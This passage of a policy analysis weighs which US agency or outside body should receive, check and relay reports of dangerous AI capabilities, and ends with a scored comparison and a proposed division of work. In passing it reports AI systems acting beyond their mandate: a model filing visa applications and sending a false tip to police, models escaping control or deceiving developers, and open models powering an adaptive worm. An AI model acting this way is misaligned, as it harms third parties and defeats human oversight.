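3. It can protect both classified information and companies' trade secrets.
4. It can quickly reach the people who must respond, from software makers to DNA suppliers.
5. It has legal authority to receive and share reports, and to demand facts that a company leaves out.
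6. It has no stake in the finding, so it gains nothing by using or burying it.

The sharpest conflict is between trust and authority. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short. Those details help people prevent the next incident, but they could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Anthropic attracted attention in October after telling the government about its model's visa applications and a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how the administration then took a more active stance towards the whole industry.

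An office that receives reports should have the authority to investigate, so that it doesn't have to rely on what a company sends. The European Union's AI Office used that authority when it judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation.

Secrecy conflicts with reach, since each additional person warned could leak the warning. Secrecy can also damage trust, because an office that works mostly behind security clearances may be unable to tell a university researcher what happened to her report. Experts with no stake are hard to find, because many of the people who best understand an AI model's hacking skills work for the company that sells it or for an agency that would like to use it.

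How much each test should count depends on what the channel is for. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to specific public purposes. Reach matters most if the channel is mainly for warning defenders, while authority matters most if it is mainly for catching companies that break rules.

### BIS and CAISI

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS, the export control agency, to run the channel in their 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists. BIS was receiving developers' test results at the time, had staff who understood AI hardware, and knew the cloud companies that might have to stop running a dangerous model. It is also used to handling the commercial secrets in export licence applications.

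The memo acknowledged that BIS had not been assigned or funded to coordinate, and that BIS shared little information with the rest of the government. BIS no longer receives the test results. Commerce has since used export controls against Fable 5, and BIS also investigates export crimes. A company would hesitate to send an ambiguous result to an agency that could respond with a licence requirement, so the main argument for BIS in 2024 is now much weaker.

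CAISI has more support as the government's technical centre. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that CAISI lead the federal agencies on AI risks and get enough money to do so. CAISI already tests unreleased models, and its TRAINS group gives it contacts in the agencies that deal with weapons. Kraprayoon and colleagues, writing about CAISI's predecessor, noted that companies might worry less about reporting to NIST because it is not a regulator.

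That advantage is smaller than it looks, because CAISI and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary. The head of BIS has said that assessing the evidence against Fable 5 was CAISI's job, so a finding sent to CAISI could become the basis for a BIS restriction. CAISI also has a small budget, no statute of its own and, reportedly, an informal line to the White House. A law could fix most of these problems by giving CAISI a protected role and limiting what it may pass to BIS.

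### CISA

CISA has the most relevant experience because it already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws under its own statute. Kraprayoon and colleagues list it as an alternative to BIS. They add that its parent department deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats as well as cybersecurity, and can exempt advisory groups from rules requiring public meetings.

It can also offer companies a legal protection that most other candidates lack. Under a 2002 law, companies can voluntarily give Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure. The law keeps qualifying information out of public-records releases and restricts its use in civil lawsuits. A report that a model can break into power companies might well qualify, but it would be much harder to qualify a report that a model gives beginners biological help.

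*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for the government to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like banking or water, and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. That would improve CISA's relationships with developers, but protecting an AI company from attackers is a different job from assessing what its model can do.

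CISA lacks biologists, has lost staff and has weak standing in Washington. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the agency was missing from public discussions of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could hamper the Force's work with infrastructure operators. If the White House leaves CISA out of meetings, the agency will also struggle to get others to act on its warnings.

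### The NSA and Emil Michael's office

Executive Order 14409 has already made the NSA the main judge of cyber capabilities, though none of the main proposals makes it the public's reporting office. The NSA has hacking expertise, can protect secrets, and can brief the military within hours. Developers that join the testing programme will be talking to it anyway. But it has a conflict of interest, because it could use a new hacking capability itself. It also has little to offer a biologist, and many independent researchers would be reluctant to send their work to an intelligence agency.

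Michael's office is the only candidate that the administration has told to build a system. Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the Force's leaders, so he can get a report to senior officials quickly. His system could be receiving reports long before Congress creates a channel.

According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*, Michael has said he would use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. The threat may lead companies to report more of the incidents that outsiders are likely to discover. It is less likely to make them report doubtful test results early, because a company can decide that such results aren't worth reporting. The Defense Department is also a large customer for AI, so a company might reasonably ask whether its reports would be kept out of contract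 negotiations.

### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department has nuclear weapons specialists, powerful computers and buildings where people can test models on classified questions. Some of its laboratories employ biologists and chemists. In 2025 its nuclear security staff helped Anthropic build a filter to recognise dangerous nuclear questions, so the department has some experience sharing specialist knowledge with a developer. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want the department to run compulsory testing of advanced models.

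Kraprayoon and colleagues considered the department's office for emerging technology as a host, but warned that it was much smaller than the alternatives. The laboratories' expertise would be more useful for checking a report than for receiving it. The department has strong ties to electricity companies and nuclear sites, but not to hospitals, DNA suppliers or most software makers. It also uses advanced AI in its own research, including weapons work, so it isn't disinterested.

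### The FBI and the Director of National Intelligence

Hugging Face went to the FBI when it discovered the break-in, which made sense because it appeared to be the victim of a crime. The bureau has offices across the country, can protect secrets and can get a warrant. But most capability findings don't involve a suspect, and a researcher who tested whether a model would reveal weapons information might worry about being treated as a suspect.

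The DNI already chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His office could compare findings with intelligence on foreign models and send warnings to every intelligence agency. It oversees the National Counterterrorism Center, so it has experience gathering information from many agencies. Hersman's proposed threat-sharing centre would use some of the same expertise, but she would keep it separate from foreign intelligence collection.

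The DNI would be an awkward recipient of reports from the public. Privacy rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans, and most findings would concern American companies. The agencies the DNI oversees would also be among those most interested in using a new capability.

### A new regulator

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would all put a regulator in the Commerce Department. A regulator could demand test records, fine a company that concealed a danger and, in an emergency, stop the model. Congress could also give it duties that no agency has now, such as replying to every finder and warning everyone at risk. No other candidate could be sure of getting all the relevant information from an unwilling company.

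But those powers would make voluntary reporting less attractive. A regulator might also want to play down a finding. Under MONITOR, it would have to approve each advanced model before release, so a later report of a serious danger could suggest that its approval had been a mistake. The regulator would also need time to hire staff.

### Bodies outside government

If the government can't create a coordinating office, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest using MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Either could start without a new law and hire more easily than an agency. The institute's CERT/CC has decades of experience working with people who find security flaws, and both organisations know how to handle classified work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that federal research centres' contracts restrict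 outside work, which keeps the centres independent of developers.

Their independence from the government is less clear. The Defense Department sponsors the Software Engineering Institute through the research office that Michael now heads. A civilian agency could be the sponsor instead, as NIST was when it chose MITRE to run a cybersecurity research centre in 2014. But an outside body also depends on its sponsor renewing its contract. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to work on the public catalogue of software flaws came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it.

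An outside coordinator that passed information between competing companies might also need protection from antitrust claims. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest either passing a law or getting a letter from the Federal Trade Commission that promises not to act. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders, so the administration could probably arrange the letter quickly, but the letter would not stop a private company from suing.

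An industry forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would have better access to frontier models and the people who build them. But its members could agree to keep an embarrassing finding quiet. It is also poorly placed to deal with models that anyone can download, because the developer may never learn what someone has done with a downloaded model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that covers open models and AI agents. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm (a program that spreads itself) that changed its strategy as it moved between devices.

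A new independent reporting service, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots, would have the least reason to use or bury a finding. It would be a good place for a frightened employee to go. But it would start with few technical staff, few contacts among defenders and little power over companies.

### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are judgements about how well each candidate could handle dangerous capabilities in general as of December 2026. Ratings for the two bodies that don't exist assume they would start competently. "Strong" counts as two points, "fair" as one and "weak" as zero.

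| Candidate | Trust | Expertise | Secrecy | Reach | Authority | No stake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Fair | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong | 8 |
| University centre | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair | 7 |
| CAISI | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | 6 |
| Energy Department | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair | 6 |
| New regulator | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong | Fair | 6 |
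| BIS | Weak | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | 5 |
| FBI | Weak | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | 5 |
| Independent service | Strong | Weak | Fair | Weak | Weak | Strong | 5 |
| NSA | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | 4 |
| DNI | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | 4 |
| Industry forum | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak | 4 |
| Michael's office | Weak | Fair | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | 3 |

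CISA's lead is fragile. It comes first or ties for first if any one test counts double, but if trust or secrecy counts triple, the university centre overtakes it by 11 points to 10. For biological findings alone, CISA's ratings for expertise, reach and authority would drop to weak, and its total would fall to 4, below CAISI and the Energy Department.

The case against using the NSA, the DNI or Michael's office as the public's point of contact is stronger. The Energy Department rates at least as well as each of them on every test, so no change in the weights could put any of them ahead of it. Anyone who prefers one of them would have to dispute the ratings, perhaps by showing that developers already report freely to the NSA. Similarly, no change in the weights could put an industry forum ahead of CAISI.

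The best argument for dividing the work is that no candidate is strong on both trust and authority, however the six tests are weighted, and none is strong on more than two of them.

### Dividing the work

Different parts of the channel need to pass different tests. The office that receives reports mainly needs to be trusted, keep reports secret and have no stake in the findings. Whoever checks the reports needs expertise, and whoever issues warnings needs to be able to get them to the right people. Authority matters when a company refuses to cooperate.

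#### One intake point with specialists behind it

The government already divides responsibility for critical infrastructure in a similar way. The Treasury is the lead agency for banks, the Energy Department for electricity and the Environmental Protection Agency for water, while CISA coordinates the overall effort. Kraprayoon and colleagues based their working groups on this system. They point out that the president could assign lead agencies by executive order, without waiting for Congress.

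The system for reporting oil and chemical spills is a simpler model for the public. Anyone can call the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs around the clock, and its staff pass the report to the responsible officials. The caller doesn't need to know whether the Coast Guard or the Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for the spill. The university researchers with the biological finding need the same kind of service.

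A report could get stuck between offices, especially if it concerns a model that escaped control and no agency considers that its job. Responsibility can easily become unclear, as it has with Gold Eagle, which has several managers and uncertain leadership. One named official should therefore be responsible for each report until a specialist agency accepts it in writing, and the agency should have a deadline for doing so.

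The government is moving towards several intake points for reports. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells developers to notify the government after an AI control incident. Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Michael's system would add another channel. With several channels, a company might tell one office and assume that the others know.

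#### Separate cyber and biological channels

Separate channels would suit cyber and biological findings, which have to be handled at different speeds. Cyber defenders may need a warning within hours to start patching, and many of them can safely receive it. A biological finding may need weeks of checking, and only a few people should see the details. CISA could start a cyber channel fairly quickly using its existing platform, while the health department and CAISI built a biological one.

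But the same general-purpose model might be dangerous in both areas, and evidence that it deceives its developer wouldn't fit naturally in either channel. Staff who saw only half the reports could also miss a pattern. If the government does create two channels, they should use one form and one shared register.

#### A neutral recipient that removes names

NASA passes pilots' safety reports to the aviation regulator without naming the pilots. A neutral recipient of AI reports could do the same for employees and independent researchers. It could also relay CAISI's questions to them, so that CAISI could check the evidence without learning who sent it. Congress would have to protect the recipient's files from subpoenas, or a company could try to get the sender's name through a lawsuit.

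This would help developers less, because officials need to know which model is dangerous before they can do much about it. An employee might also be easy to identify if only three people saw the test result, and the recipient would have to warn her about that before forwarding anything.

#### A workable combination

The university centre and the neutral recipient could be the same body. A research centre with a civilian sponsor would run the intake office and remove names from reports where it could. CAISI would check most reports with help from the national laboratories. CISA would issue cyber warnings, the health department biological ones and the Energy Department nuclear ones. The NSA would receive cyber findings at the same time as CISA, so that it could help with the analysis but couldn't hold up a warning.

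If Congress creates a regulator, developers could send their compulsory reports directly to it. The regulator would also receive voluntary reports of urgent dangers, but the law could bar it from punishing a company solely for what the company had promptly and honestly volunteered.

This arrangement would be slower than a single office, and more people would handle sensitive reports. It would also go against the recent trend, since CISA has just brought the platform for reporting software flaws in-house from Carnegie Mellon. Without new legislation, a joint desk run by CAISI and CISA would be easier to set up. It would have the right mix of skills for cyber findings and a reasonable base of skills for biological ones, but finders would have to rely on the administration's promise alone that their reports would not reach the enforcers.

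### Who would check the operator?

Most of the channel's work would be secret, so outsiders would rarely know if staff ignored a report or an agency misused one. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, could examine the files. They could also submit a realistic but invented finding and time the response, which would test the channel better than asking its staff how well it was doing.

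An inspector general running the channel would have more freedom in some departments than in others. The secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, although Congress must be told. The Commerce Secretary has no equivalent power. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

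A divided channel needs a joint audit, because each inspector general would otherwise see only one agency's part. As a precedent, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the DNI's office, to report jointly to Congress every two years on how the government shares cyber threat information. That duty will lapse with the rest of the act on December 11 unless Congress extends it.

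Congress would also need regular reports. CNAS recommends that a working group on AI and national security, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, provide them. CNAS also recommends a way to review incidents and learn from them. For a disclosure channel, the most useful report would list every finding that officials had kept secret past its review date, with the reason. It should also state whether any intelligence or military agency had used a reported capability before defenders were warned. The details could go to a few committees in a classified annex. Those should include the committees that oversee Commerce and public health as well as the intelligence committees, which are used to seeing such matters mainly from the agencies' side.

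The office could publish yearly statistics without revealing anything dangerous. They should show how many reports came from developers, employees and outsiders, how many reports turned out to be wrong, how long finders waited for an answer, and how long defenders waited for a warning. With so few frontier developers, some figures might reveal which company had reported what, so the office could publish ranges or wait a year. The intelligence agencies already publish the number of software flaws they disclose, so it is hard to argue that even a total must stay secret.

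An operator outside government would need these duties written into its contract. Public-records law generally doesn't cover a private body's own files, and an inspector general could normally investigate the operator only through the agency that pays for it. The contract should also prevent that agency from ending it early because the agency disliked a warning.
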